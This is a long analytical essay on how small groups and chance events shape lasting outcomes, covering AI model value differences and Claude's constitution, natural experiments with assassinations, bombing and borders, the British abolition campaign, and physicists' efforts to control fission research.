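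Models from different developers differ more on hard choices. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested conflicts between values on which models disagreed strongly, and found that models from the same company usually had similar priorities. The study doesn't measure how often models disagree, because the researchers selected cases where they did. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) avoided that problem by comparing models with physicians on clinical decisions. The models' priorities varied about as much as the physicians', with no significant difference between the groups.

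*The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, such as a colour or a dance, and traced the difference between a conventional model and one of the most unusual to post-training. Post-training costs far less than pretraining, so it is the stage at which a small team has the most freedom. Training on much of the same text may give competing models similar opinions on ordinary matters, but a team can still decide what its model does when two good aims conflict.

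### Conventions among AI agents

Models increasingly work together as agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and groups of them can develop habits that nobody trained them to have. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play a version of the naming game that Centola and colleagues had used with people. As with people, each group settled on one name without central instruction. Groups could also consistently favour a particular name, even when individual agents showed no initial preference for it.

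Small groups of agents that always used a different name could overturn the convention. The number required depended on the agents' model and how strongly the wider group favoured the existing name. The 25% threshold from the human experiment is therefore a poor guide to AI agents. Even among people, minorities as small as 0.3% have set off large changes in studies cited by Ashery and colleagues.

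The result matters more for outsiders who control only a few agents in a shared system than for a developer, which can retrain the model behind every agent or add a line to all their instructions. If a small committed minority is enough with some models, a rival or a criminal might change how the whole group behaves without access to anyone's training process. However, the agents, like Centola's volunteers, had little at stake.

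### Claude's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document describing the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. The document lists five people as authors, along with several Claude models and many other contributors. It mostly explains principles and the reasons for them, whereas Anthropic's earlier approach relied on a simple list of rules, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*. It still includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

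Anthropic uses Claude's constitution to produce training examples and to rank a model's possible answers, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). Unlike the minorities Centola studied, a few authors can therefore influence every conversation with the models trained on it without persuading the users of anything.

There is good evidence that the text reached at least one model. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values in late 2025, before Anthropic published it. The document wasn't in the instructions the model receives at the start of a conversation, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training.

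But a model can recite a text without following it. Anthropic says the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but also that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. The stress test of model specifications found that Claude models consistently gave high priority to ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. We would expect this if Anthropic's written principles worked, but other parts of the company's training could equally explain it.

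A better test would train two copies of one base model with constitutions that differ in a single passage. If the copies then behaved differently in the situations that passage covers, the wording would be the cause. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Claude. An effect is plausible, since Tice and colleagues found that documents about how AI systems behave changed their models' choices.

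Even a strong effect would not show how much these particular authors mattered, since any large company would probably forbid help with biological weapons and ask its model to be honest with customers. The authors have the most influence through passages that a different team would have written differently, such as those on when Claude should refuse an instruction from Anthropic itself.

### Whether an effect reaches the next generation

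None of these experiments shows a change surviving in a successor that developers pretrained from scratch without repeating the intervention. Tice and colleagues did pretrain from scratch, but they put the documents into the training text of the same models they tested. Tang and colleagues used student models that differed from their teachers, but trained them directly on the teachers' outputs after pretraining. An older model's outputs might be only a small part of a real successor's training data, which could make the effect too weak to detect.

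*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values expressed by later and larger Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, clustered more tightly and were further from those of human survey respondents. The comparison doesn't show whether this consistent shift came from the company's methods, the models' growing size or the text they have in common. Closely related models can also diverge. In the one-word census, the most common answers of two DeepSeek releases differed in 40 of 96 categories.

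Published text is another possible route, because later models may be trained on what people write about earlier ones, but the amount required is discouraging for a small group. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of artificial documents. That equals roughly 157,000 documents the length of Claude's constitution, which has about 35,000 tokens. Adding documents only at the end of base training would still take about 14,000 of that length. A developer can generate that much text with its own models and control how often it appears in training, but an outsider would have to publish it and hope that developers didn't filter it out.

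To measure properly whether a change survives across generations of models, researchers would have to alter one model, use its outputs to help train a successor that starts from new random weights, and repeat this for several generations alongside an unaltered line. Tice and colleagues found a 25-point difference after post-training. If each generation kept half of the previous one's difference, about three points would remain after three generations. A developer could instead keep the full difference by adding the same documents to the training data each time. The effect would then last as long as the people in charge of training wanted it and could afford it.

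## Natural experiments with leaders, wars and old institutions

Nobody can rerun a country's history, but accidents sometimes create a natural experiment, in which chance rather than a researcher determines who gets a treatment. If two groups of countries were alike beforehand and only chance determined which group got the treatment, a later difference between them is probably an effect of it. The treatments in this section are murders, illnesses, bombing campaigns, borders and forced labour, which no researcher could assign. Researchers measured their effects on whole governments and economies, in one case two centuries later.

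### Assassins who missed

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) studies the effects of assassinating a leader by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. People are more likely to attack a leader when a country is already in trouble, so comparing countries where an assassin killed the leader with countries where nobody tried would confuse the effects of the killing with the effects of the trouble. Among attempts, success can depend on chance rather than on the state of the country. In November 1939, for example, a bomb in a Munich beer hall exploded thirteen minutes after Hitler had left. He had cut his speech short to catch a train because fog had grounded his plane.

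The economists Jones and Olken found 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They focused on 251 serious attempts, in which the attacker used the weapon, and these killed 59 leaders. Success isn't pure luck, because guns kill more often than bombs and a leader who faces several attempts in a year is more likely to die. Adjusting for the type of weapon and the number of attempts hardly changed the results.

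A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an assassin killed its autocrat than after an assassin tried and failed. The difference was still visible ten years later. Over the twenty years after the attack, the share of leadership changes that followed the country's normal rules was about 19 points higher where the assassin had succeeded. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on institutions.

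These estimates are imprecise. The standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 2 to 24 points for autocrats. For democratic leaders, the range is about −17 to 15 points, so a sizeable effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Delatte and Sherstnev (2022), in *Reproduction with DoubleML of 'Hit or Miss?'*, reproduced the figures exactly from the original data. With other statistical methods, the estimate for autocrats was between 11 and 16 points. These results are reassuring about the calculations, but they don't test the finding on new cases, because all of the methods used the same attempts.

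### A large effect with poor aim

The 13 points are the difference between successful and failed attempts, but a would-be assassin can only choose whether to make an attempt, and about three-quarters of serious attempts fail. Jones and Olken also found signs that a failed attempt makes a move to democracy slightly less likely than no attempt, perhaps because a ruler who survives cracks down on opponents. This part of the evidence is weaker because attackers choose when to strike, so chance doesn't determine which countries have attempts.

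We can work out what these figures imply. Let f be the number of percentage points by which a failed attempt lowers the chance of a move to democracy, compared with no attempt. A successful attempt then raises it by 13 − f. If attempts on autocrats succeed as often as serious attempts in general, which is 23.5% of the time, then:

expected effect = 0.235 × (13 − f) − 0.765 × f ≈ 3.1 − f

If a failed assassination attempt on an autocrat doesn't change the chance of democracy, attempts raise that chance by about three percentage points on average. If failure lowers the chance by one point, the average gain is about two. If failure lowers it by more than about three, attempts make democracy less likely on average, even though killing an autocrat makes it more likely.

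An assassination attempt can therefore have a large effect on a country and still be nearly useless as a way to steer it. Whether the attempt succeeds may change the country's institutions for a decade or more, but the assassin can expect only a small shift in a predictable direction. Moves to democracy are also rare in any given year, so most countries that lost an autocrat to assassination remained autocracies. Many assassins weren't trying to bring about democracy anyway.

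### Leaders who died of natural causes

Jones and Olken had earlier used leaders' deaths from natural causes or accidents to test whether leaders affect economic growth. This is hard to test because growth also affects whether leaders stay in power. American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession, and coups are less common when the economy is doing well. A change of government could therefore coincide with a change in growth even if leaders made no difference. But the timing of a fatal heart attack or plane crash doesn't normally depend on the economy.

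*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) covers 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 105 died in office: 65 from natural causes, 12 in accidents and 28 by assassination. Jones and Olken left out the assassinations and had enough economic growth data for 57 of the other deaths. For each death, they compared average growth in the years before and after, and asked whether the change was larger than the country's usual ups and downs.

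Suppose a country's annual growth varies at random with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The difference between two five-year averages then has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, even if leaders have no effect. If leaders differ in quality by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each successor is unrelated to the last, the standard deviation of the difference rises to about 3.8 points. Nobody could detect this increase in one country, but it can show up in data from dozens of leaders' deaths.

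Jones and Olken estimated that growth varied between leaders by 1.5 points a year. An extra 1.5 points for ten years leaves an economy about 16% larger. They found the effect only in autocracies, and it was strongest where the ruler had no legislature or rival parties to deal with. An autocrat's death may be one of the few things that reliably loosens such a regime, although that might not help against an autocracy run largely by AI. Monetary policy also tended to change when a leader died. The evidence on trade and public spending was ambiguous, and wars were too rare for the test to be very informative about them.

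The test treats a boom and a slump alike, so it can show that leaders differ but not which kind of leader is better. It can also miss an effect when each successor resembles the person who died. If a ruling party always promotes people with the same training and opinions, replacing one leader with another would change nothing. Its leaders would then look unimportant, even though the party's way of choosing them might matter a great deal.

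### Leadership or luck

A leader's sudden death can be disruptive in itself, because ministers may fight over the succession and investors may wait to see who wins. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used simulated data to show that such disruption can make Jones and Olken's test detect leader effects where there are none. There is some sign of disruption in the real data too. Besley and colleagues found that growth was on average 0.2 percentage points a year lower in the five years after an unexpected change of leader. If deaths only swapped one leader for another at random, the average change should be about zero. Jones and Olken tried leaving out the first year or two after each death, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

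Berry and Fowler devised a different test that uses every leader, however they left office. They measure how much of the variation in growth seems to depend on who was in charge. Then they shuffle the order of each country's leaders many times, keeping the length of each leader's tenure, and check whether the real order explains more of the variation than the shuffled ones.

The shuffling is important because leaders can easily appear to matter when they don't. When Berry and Fowler assigned American mayors to random periods, the mayors still seemed to explain 61% of the variation in employment, because some cities had more jobs throughout and good and bad years tended to come in runs. The real mayors explained no more than we would expect by chance.

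National leaders passed this stricter test, and they again mattered more in autocracies than in democracies. American state governors affected public finances and crime but not overall prosperity. Sports coaches had the largest effects, and there was little evidence that chief executives affected their companies' performance. Smith and Gray have since extended the method to premodern rulers in *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*.

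The result for chief executives applies only indirectly to frontier developers, because the outcomes studied were financial, such as cash flow, debt and return on assets. Two executives could produce the same return with very different products. Companies that hire carefully may also be choosing among similar candidates, in which case the test would find no effect even if a random replacement would have ruined the company. Berry and Fowler's simulations also show that the test often misses effects that account for only about 5% of the variation.

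### Which leaders were they?

If leaders matter in general, we may be able to identify the good ones. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to do this for 650 leaders who had held office for at least three years. They adapted the method economists use to judge schoolteachers from their pupils' test scores. The method takes average growth under a leader, adjusts for growth under the country's other leaders, and moves the estimate towards that of a typical leader, because much of any unusual record is luck.

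The estimates have to be pulled very strongly toward the average. On average, a leader whose growth record is six points better than normal deserves credit for only about one of those points. In simulations where Easterly and Pennings knew each leader's true effect, assuming that all leaders were equally good was more accurate than judging them by average growth in office. Only about 45 of the 650 real leaders had an effect that the method could distinguish from zero.

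Several of the 45 surprised the researchers, and some famous leaders were missing. Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, had the largest positive effect, as his reputation suggests. Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general who overthrew Haiti's elected president and brought on crippling foreign sanctions, had the most significant negative effect. Leaders' effects on growth also seem to differ more in autocracies than in democracies, but growth in autocracies is so erratic that it is no easier to tell which autocrats affected it.

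This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to steer a country by choosing its leader. Easterly and Pennings had decades of hindsight and still couldn't tell whether most leaders had helped or harmed growth, while people choosing a leader have to judge before there are any results. They may know more about the candidate's character than a growth record can show, and they may care about things other than growth, such as whether the leader will respect the courts. Still, they should be less confident than they usually are.

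### Cities that grew back

Wartime bombing is a far larger shock than the death of one person, but its effects on where people live have often faded. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied the American bombing of Japan in the Second World War, which hit 66 cities and destroyed almost half of their buildings. Some cities lost up to half their people to death and flight. If early advantages were all that made a city large, badly damaged cities should have stayed behind while spared cities pulled further ahead.

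Instead, the cities that had lost the most people grew fastest after the war, and most regained their former place among Japanese cities within about fifteen to twenty years. Even Nagasaki and Hiroshima returned to their pre-war trends, although Hiroshima took longer. This pattern resembles the return-to-trend model, in which a deviation shrinks at each step. Davis and Weinstein later found that cities recovered their shares of particular industries as well as their populations.

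In *The Long-run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* (2011), the economists Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland looked for lasting damage from American bombing. American aircraft dropped more bombs in Indochina than all sides had dropped in the Second World War, and concentrated on some districts far more than others. The heaviest bombing was around the 17th parallel, which diplomats had chosen in 1954 as a temporary border. Miguel and Roland used distance from that line to separate the effects of bombing from commanders' reasons for choosing targets. They found no robust difference by 2002 in poverty, literacy, electricity supply or population density between heavily and lightly bombed districts.

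But bombed areas don't always recover. Later studies found that heavily bombed parts of Laos and Cambodia were still poorer or farmed less productively decades afterwards. One reason is that many bombs failed to explode and are still in the ground. In Cambodia, the political scientist Erin Lin found that the damage was worst where the soil was fertile, because bombs that landed in soft earth were less likely to explode. Farmers there still avoid good land or work it by hand.

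### Borders that kept their effect

From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish authorities in what are now Peru and Bolivia ran a forced-labour system called the mita. More than 200 communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), the economist Melissa Dell compared places just inside the mita's boundary with places just outside it, along a stretch where the land and the people had been similar. Around 2000, nearly two centuries after the mita ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25% less than those outside, and the share of children with stunted growth was about six percentage points higher.

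Dell also looked at why the effect had lasted. The colonial government had discouraged large private estates inside the boundary, because they would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, landowners built up estates and later used their influence to get roads. Places inside the boundary still had fewer roads at the time of the study, and more of their people were subsistence farmers. It is surprising that the places without powerful landlords did worse. Dell's explanation is that villagers there had neither secure rights to land nor political influence.

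Korea is a more familiar case. One night in August 1945, two American officers, Dean Rusk and Charles Bonesteel, had about half an hour to propose a line between the zones where Soviet and American troops would accept the Japanese surrender. Using a small map, they chose the 38th parallel, mainly because it kept Seoul on the American side. People on both sides shared a language and a history, and the North started with most of the heavy industry. South Korea's central bank has recently estimated income per person in the South at nearly thirty times that in the North.

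Few people would have predicted this in 1955. The North may well have remained richer for years after the Korean War, and the South's rapid growth began under a military ruler. The line alone therefore can't explain the gap, and with just one pair of countries we can't say how much depended on institutions, foreign allies or the particular people in charge. But the line determined which government each Korean lived under, and two officers helped decide where it ran.

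### What keeps an effect going

Bombing destroyed buildings and killed people, but it left most of the reasons for a city's existence in place. Japan is mountainous, and its few coastal plains and good harbours were as useful in 1950 as in 1940. Survivors still owned land, knew their trades and had relatives to return to. The mita and the division of Korea, by contrast, changed who held land, who made the rules and who could travel where. People who gained from the new arrangements had the means to keep them, while the losers had little power to change them.

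Lasting effects can also take sustained effort to produce or maintain. Spanish officials enforced the mita for 239 years, and its effects had lasted slightly less time than that when Dell measured them. Capoccia and Kelemen's measure of temporal leverage compares how long an effect lasts with the length of the period that produced it, and the mita scores poorly on it. In Korea, two armies still guard the border. The income gap is therefore evidence that a division can have huge effects for as long as someone maintains it, but it doesn't show how much of the gap would survive reunification.

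The division of Germany provides a test of that kind. Before the Second World War, Berlin had the country's leading airport. After the division, airlines moved to Frankfurt, which kept its lead when the country reunited in 1990. The economists Stephen Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf argued in *History and Industry Location* (2011) that either city could have served as the main hub. Moving the hub back to Berlin would have meant building an expensive new one for little gain. The temporary shock had a lasting effect because there was more than one good location and airlines benefit from using the same hub, whereas there was probably only one good place to rebuild a Japanese port.

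### The dispute over spatial noise

Dell's paper belongs to a large body of work, usually called the persistence literature, that links conditions in the distant past to differences between places today. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economic historian Morgan Kelly argued that many of this literature's findings could be coincidences that arise because neighbouring places tend to be alike in income, religion, climate and much else. If we draw two maps at random, but make each one vary smoothly from place to place, areas with high values on one will often line up by chance with areas of high or low values on the other. Standard statistical tests can then show a strong relationship between two unrelated things.

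The reason is that the tests overstate the amount of evidence. Suppose a study covers 100 districts in ten regions, and the districts within each region are practically identical. The study effectively has ten observations instead of 100, so its standard error should be about 3.2 times as large (the square root of ten). An estimate four standard errors from zero looks almost certain to be real, but after the correction it is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, which could easily be chance.

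Kelly checked 27 studies from leading journals by replacing the historical variable with computer-generated noise that had a similar spatial pattern. In many, the noise fitted the modern outcome about as well as the real variable, or better. A follow-up, *Understanding Persistence* (2020), added simple controls for broad geographical trends to 25 studies, and the effects typically shrank by more than half. Studies with more careful designs did no better on average than simple comparisons.

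One reasonable reply is that a historical cause often has a smooth geographical pattern, so controls that remove all smooth patterns can remove a real effect. Random noise can also match a real cause by luck if someone draws enough samples. The best studies also don't rely on one correlation. Dell compares places close to a boundary, which leaves less room for distant trends, and her evidence on estates and roads would be an odd coincidence if the mita had done nothing. But a boundary comparison can still go wrong when few places lie near the line, and it is easy to construct a plausible story about the intervening centuries once we know the outcome.

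Much of the argument is now about methods. In 2024, the econometricians Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson showed how to test for the strongest kind of spatial dependence and correct for it. Sascha Becker, David Boll and Hans-Joachim Voth have written software for these tests, and Voth is himself a prominent author of persistence studies. In 2025, Kelly and Timothy Conley published a revised version of the original critique, with a procedure for removing geographical trends and checking results against artificial noise. So both sides accept that spatial noise is a problem, but they haven't settled how many of the older findings survive it. For now, it seems wise to put more weight on studies that pass these tests and trace how the effect was handed down.

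### Accidents, aims and the whole world

Natural experiments are good at measuring how large an effect was and how long it lasted, because the comparison group shows roughly what would have happened otherwise. They are much worse at measuring what people can do on purpose. Researchers look for events that nobody directed at one of the groups, since deliberate targeting would make the groups different from the start. A well-informed group might have a larger effect than the average accident by choosing when to act. It might also have a smaller one, because opponents react differently to a deliberate plan than to a leader's fatal heart attack.

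The comparisons also miss anything that affects both groups equally. If the war had made every district of Vietnam 20% poorer, heavily and lightly bombed districts would still look the same, so Miguel and Roland do not claim that the country as a whole escaped unharmed. The problem is worse for global outcomes. If one company's decision changed how AI developed everywhere, there would be no unaffected world to compare with ours.

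The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in June 1914 shows how much this leaves open. He was heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, not a national leader, so he isn't in Jones and Olken's data. One conspirator threw a bomb at him that morning and missed. Later the archduke's driver took a wrong turn and stopped near another conspirator, Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke. Princip wanted the South Slavs to be free of Austrian rule, and by the end of 1918 they had their own state. The war that led to it had killed millions, and historians still disagree about whether the war would have happened without the assassination.

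## Three small groups that tried to steer a transition

The three groups in this section planned more carefully than Princip, who could not have known what the great powers would do after he fired. A committee in London wanted to end the British slave trade, a few physicists wanted to control atomic energy, and a group of biologists wanted to make experiments with DNA safe. They left letters, minutes and reports, so we can compare what they wanted with what they got, though what would have happened without them is still a matter of judgement.

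### The London committee and the slave trade

On 22 May 1787, twelve men in London formed the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Nine were Quakers, members of a small Protestant denomination with a strong dislike of violence. The other three were Anglicans, including Thomas Clarkson, who was in his twenties and made the campaign his life's work. William Wilberforce, a member of Parliament and a friend of Prime Minister William Pitt, agreed to speak for the group in the House of Commons.

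The committee wanted Parliament to stop British ships from carrying captive Africans to the Americas. It did not ask Parliament to free the people already enslaved there. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains that the campaigners expected slavery to decline steadily once the supply of captives ended.

Clarkson toured the country looking for witnesses and setting up local committees. In his 1808 book *The History of the Rise, Progress, and Accomplishment of the Abolition*, he described how hard it was to find people who would testify. The campaigners also distributed a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed rows of bodies packed into its decks. According to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*, the ship had carried 609 captives on an earlier voyage, more than twice as many as one version of the plan allowed for. Within a few years,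 people all over Britain were signing petitions and refusing to buy sugar grown by slaves.

Parliament was much harder to persuade. The first abolition bill lost by 163 votes to 88, and the French Revolution then made many politicians wary of any reform. According to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*, the 1805 defeat was the eleventh in fifteen years.

Pitt died in January 1806, and the new government included several politicians who had long opposed the slave trade. It introduced a bill to stop British traders from supplying foreign colonies. HistoryNet recounts that many allies of the British West Indian planters in Parliament voted for the bill because the planters competed with those colonies. Wilberforce and his friends kept quiet during the early debates. Few supporters of the slave trade seem to have noticed that the bill would end between two-thirds and three-quarters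 of it, according to Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning*. In February 1807 the House of Commons voted by 283 to 16 to abolish the rest.

The ban was hard to enforce. John Kells Ingram, in *A History of Slavery and Serfdom* (1895), reported that smugglers made a good profit if one voyage in three succeeded. The navy would therefore have had to stop more than two ships in every three to make smuggling unprofitable. In 1811 Parliament made slave trading a crime punishable by transportation to a penal colony, which put the traders at risk as well as their cargo.

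Slavery itself did not decline as the campaigners had expected. They asked for a register of enslaved people, then better treatment, then gradual emancipation, and finally immediate emancipation. In 1833 Parliament passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire and paid the slave owners £20 million. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the campaign in Parliament by 1833, would reportedly have been satisfied in 1824 if ending slavery had taken another seventy years.

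### Whether slavery was already dying

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the campaigners opposed an institution that was already failing. He attributed abolition to the falling profits of the West Indian colonies and the rise of free-market ideas after American independence.

In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher disputed the claim about profits, using trade figures to show that the British slave economy was still thriving when Parliament acted. Later events support him. More captives crossed the Atlantic in the 1820s than in any other decade except the 1780s, so demand for slaves had continued. When Britain ended slavery, the price of sugar in its shops rose by about half. The payment to slave owners equalled about 40% of the Treasury's annual spending, a large sum for a failing business. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he couldn't think of any slaveholders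 in the Americas who had given up slavery because it no longer paid.

The rest of Eric Williams's argument has lasted better. The historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy notes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that Williams's emphasis on free-market ideas led later scholars to study how abolition was connected to wider social changes. Brown thinks historians still have work to do on the connection with industrialisation. Economic interest also clearly helped in 1806, when the planters' allies voted to hurt the planters' foreign competitors. The slave trade could be very profitable overall while a particular law against it suited some of the people who profited from it.

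### How much depended on the campaigners

Brown's own explanation, in *Moral Capital* (2006), begins with the American Revolution. In the 1770s British writers mocked American rebels for demanding liberty while owning slaves, and Americans answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Hardly anyone on either side intended to free anybody, but the quarrel made slavery something to blame people for, and opposing it became a way to show virtue. Losing the colonies then led the British elite to ask what was wrong with the empire. Brown thinks that if the colonies had stayed in the empire, slaveholders there would have been too hostile to interference from London for the movement to develop in the same way.

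In Soifer's terms, the war created the permissive conditions, and the campaigners were part of the productive conditions. They had not caused the war and could not have planned for it.

Brown considers the beginning of the movement much more contingent than its eventual success. For nearly fifty years, campaigners were ready to use any change in Parliament, even one that had nothing to do with slavery. If a favourable government has a 10% chance of coming to power each year, a campaign that lasts twenty years has an 88% chance of meeting one. A group that persists depends less on luck, although somebody still has to start it and keep it going through the defeats.

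Brown rates Clarkson as the most important individual, because Clarkson was the first to think of a national public campaign and never gave it up. But he also says that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at the age of six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement of a different kind. Brown has also given different answers about how likely abolition was. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "actually very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he denies claiming that abolition was "unlikely or highly contingent". The evidence leaves room for both answers, even for Brown, who has probably thought about the question more than any other historian.

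Other countries are only a weak comparison because they influenced each other. Jacques Pierre Brissot founded a French antislavery society in 1788 after meeting Clarkson in London. France abolished slavery in 1794 after a revolt by enslaved people in its colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, but Napoleon restored it eight years later. The people of Saint-Domingue won their own freedom by war, so Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force is too strong. Denmark also decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, fifteen years before Britain did, although Danish officials acted partly because they expected Britain to follow soon.

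### MacAskill's use of the case

MacAskill made abolition a central example in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that a small number of people made a lasting change to the world's values, and that without them slavery might still be legal in many countries. He sees the present as a similar time, when values can still change before something fixes them in place.

Wyman-McCarthy finds that most historians share MacAskill's view that abolition wasn't inevitable. But he points out that Brown stresses how much depended on the circumstances of the moment, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists. The difference matters to a group that hopes to repeat the activists' success, because it can copy Clarkson's methods but can't create circumstances such as an empire's defeat in a war.

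In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill writes about moral reformers and neglects revolution, war and the payments to slave owners. Schliesser could not recall any mention of the American Civil War in the book. MacAskill says in the book that he concentrates on the surprising parts of the story, and it is not surprising that enslaved people resisted. But their resistance can be unsurprising and still have been necessary for abolition. According to EBSCO's account of the 1807 Act, the revolt in Saint-Domingue convinced many members of Parliament that ending the slave trade was in Britain's interest. A rebellion in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 later helped persuade members that slavery itself endangered the colonies.

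In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander accepts that the campaigners made slavery end sooner. He is less sure that widespread slavery would have survived until 1950 without them, since other activists might have taken up the cause. Some of MacAskill's readers think coal and steam would have ended it by making forced labour unnecessary. That argument is less convincing, because machines didn't take over the cotton harvest in the American South until after the Second World War, and Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers in an industrial economy.

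The case for a large effect on timing is therefore much stronger than the case for a permanent effect. An effect on timing was still very valuable, because British ships had been carrying tens of thousands of captives a year. Foreign ships took over part of the business, but the British government spent decades pressing other countries to stop as well.

The committee got the law it wanted, but it was wrong about what the law would do to slavery, and its members could hardly have foreseen some of the later effects. Brown thinks the movement inspired campaigns for women's rights, and he points out that European governments later used the fight against slavery as an excuse to colonise much of Africa.

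### Keeping fission secret

The physicists had to deal with governments that were preparing for war. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the nucleus of uranium, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, quickly saw that fission might make a bomb possible. Neutrons, particles found in the nucleus, can cause fission. If each fission released two neutrons and each of these split another nucleus, the number of fissions would double at every step. After eighty doublings, it would about equal the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium.

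Early in 1939 Szilard and a few colleagues, including Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller and Victor Weisskopf, tried to stop physicists from publishing their measurements of these neutrons, hoping to keep the information from Nazi Germany. They wrote to colleagues in Europe and persuaded Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem in New York, to delay publishing his results, although he disliked the idea.

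In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team refused. It published its first results in March, and in April it estimated that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is closer to 2.5, but either would be enough for a chain reaction. That month, German physicists wrote to their government about the possibility of nuclear explosives. Szilard's group gave up and published too.

The plan failed because it needed everyone to agree. If six laboratories could make the measurement and each had an 80% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all six would was about 26%. The experiment was cheap, the first team to publish would get the credit, and nobody had the authority to forbid it. Szilard's attempt probably delayed publication by a few weeks.

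Secrecy worked better in 1940. The war had given physicists in Britain and the United States a reason to cooperate, and American journals agreed to hold papers back. Szilard also persuaded Fermi's group not to publish its finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce.

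Keeping one measurement unpublished may have done little to stop Germany from building a reactor, because other German scientists suspected that impurities were to blame, and army officials thought pure graphite would cost too much. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov. In 1942 he noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a bomb project.

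### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard had meanwhile decided that if Germany might build a bomb, the United States should try to build one first. In the summer of 1939 he and Wigner visited Albert Einstein, who agreed to help. Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August, and the economist Alexander Sachs delivered it in October.

Roosevelt appointed a committee, which provided $6,000 for materials. The work then went slowly for nearly two years. British scientists did more to speed it up in 1941, when they reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready during the war. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort that autumn, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945.

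Without the letter, American officials would still have received the British report, so the United States would probably have built the bomb anyway. The letter may have brought the bomb forward by a few months, because the early committee paid for experiments that later work built on. It could also have had almost no effect if the committee's slowness kept more energetic people from taking charge.

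Even a few months' difference in timing could have been important in 1945. If the bomb had arrived a year later, the war with Japan would probably have ended without it, though perhaps after an invasion or many more months of blockade and conventional bombing. Governments might then not have learned what an atomic bomb does to a city until a later war, when more than one country had them.

The letter probably had less effect on who got the bomb first. The United States had the money, the industry and safety from air attack, while Britain lacked the resources to build a bomb alone during the war, and in 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale effort. Szilard had wanted protection against a German bomb, but Germany surrendered before the Americans had one to test, and they used theirs on Japan.

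### Seven scientists in Chicago

By June 1945 Szilard was trying to prevent that. He served on a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, which wrote a report advising the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before representatives of many countries. They argued that other countries would find it hard to trust American proposals for controlling the bomb if the United States used it on Japan without warning. They also warned that secrecy would not preserve the American lead, because others could build a bomb within a few years.

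Franck took the report to Washington. A few days later, four leading physicists advising the government, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Chicago group predicted the arms race well but had almost no effect on the decision. The project had cost about two billion dollars, the war was still going on, and the decision-makers could get different advice from equally eminent scientists. Even a successful demonstration might not have prevented the race. Stalin already had a bomb project and spies inside the American one, and seeing the weapon work would have given him another reason to hurry.

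### The Baruch Plan

After the war, scientists and officials tried to put atomic energy under international control. Early in 1946, five consultants led by David Lilienthal worked out a proposal for the State Department. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them. *The failed plan to centralize the nukes* describes the main idea as an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards, with the United States giving up its weapons once the controls were in place.

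The consultants doubted that inspectors could police national programmes, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant or secret mine would itself be a violation, and inspectors would no longer have to work out what a government intended. But the system depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the proposal.

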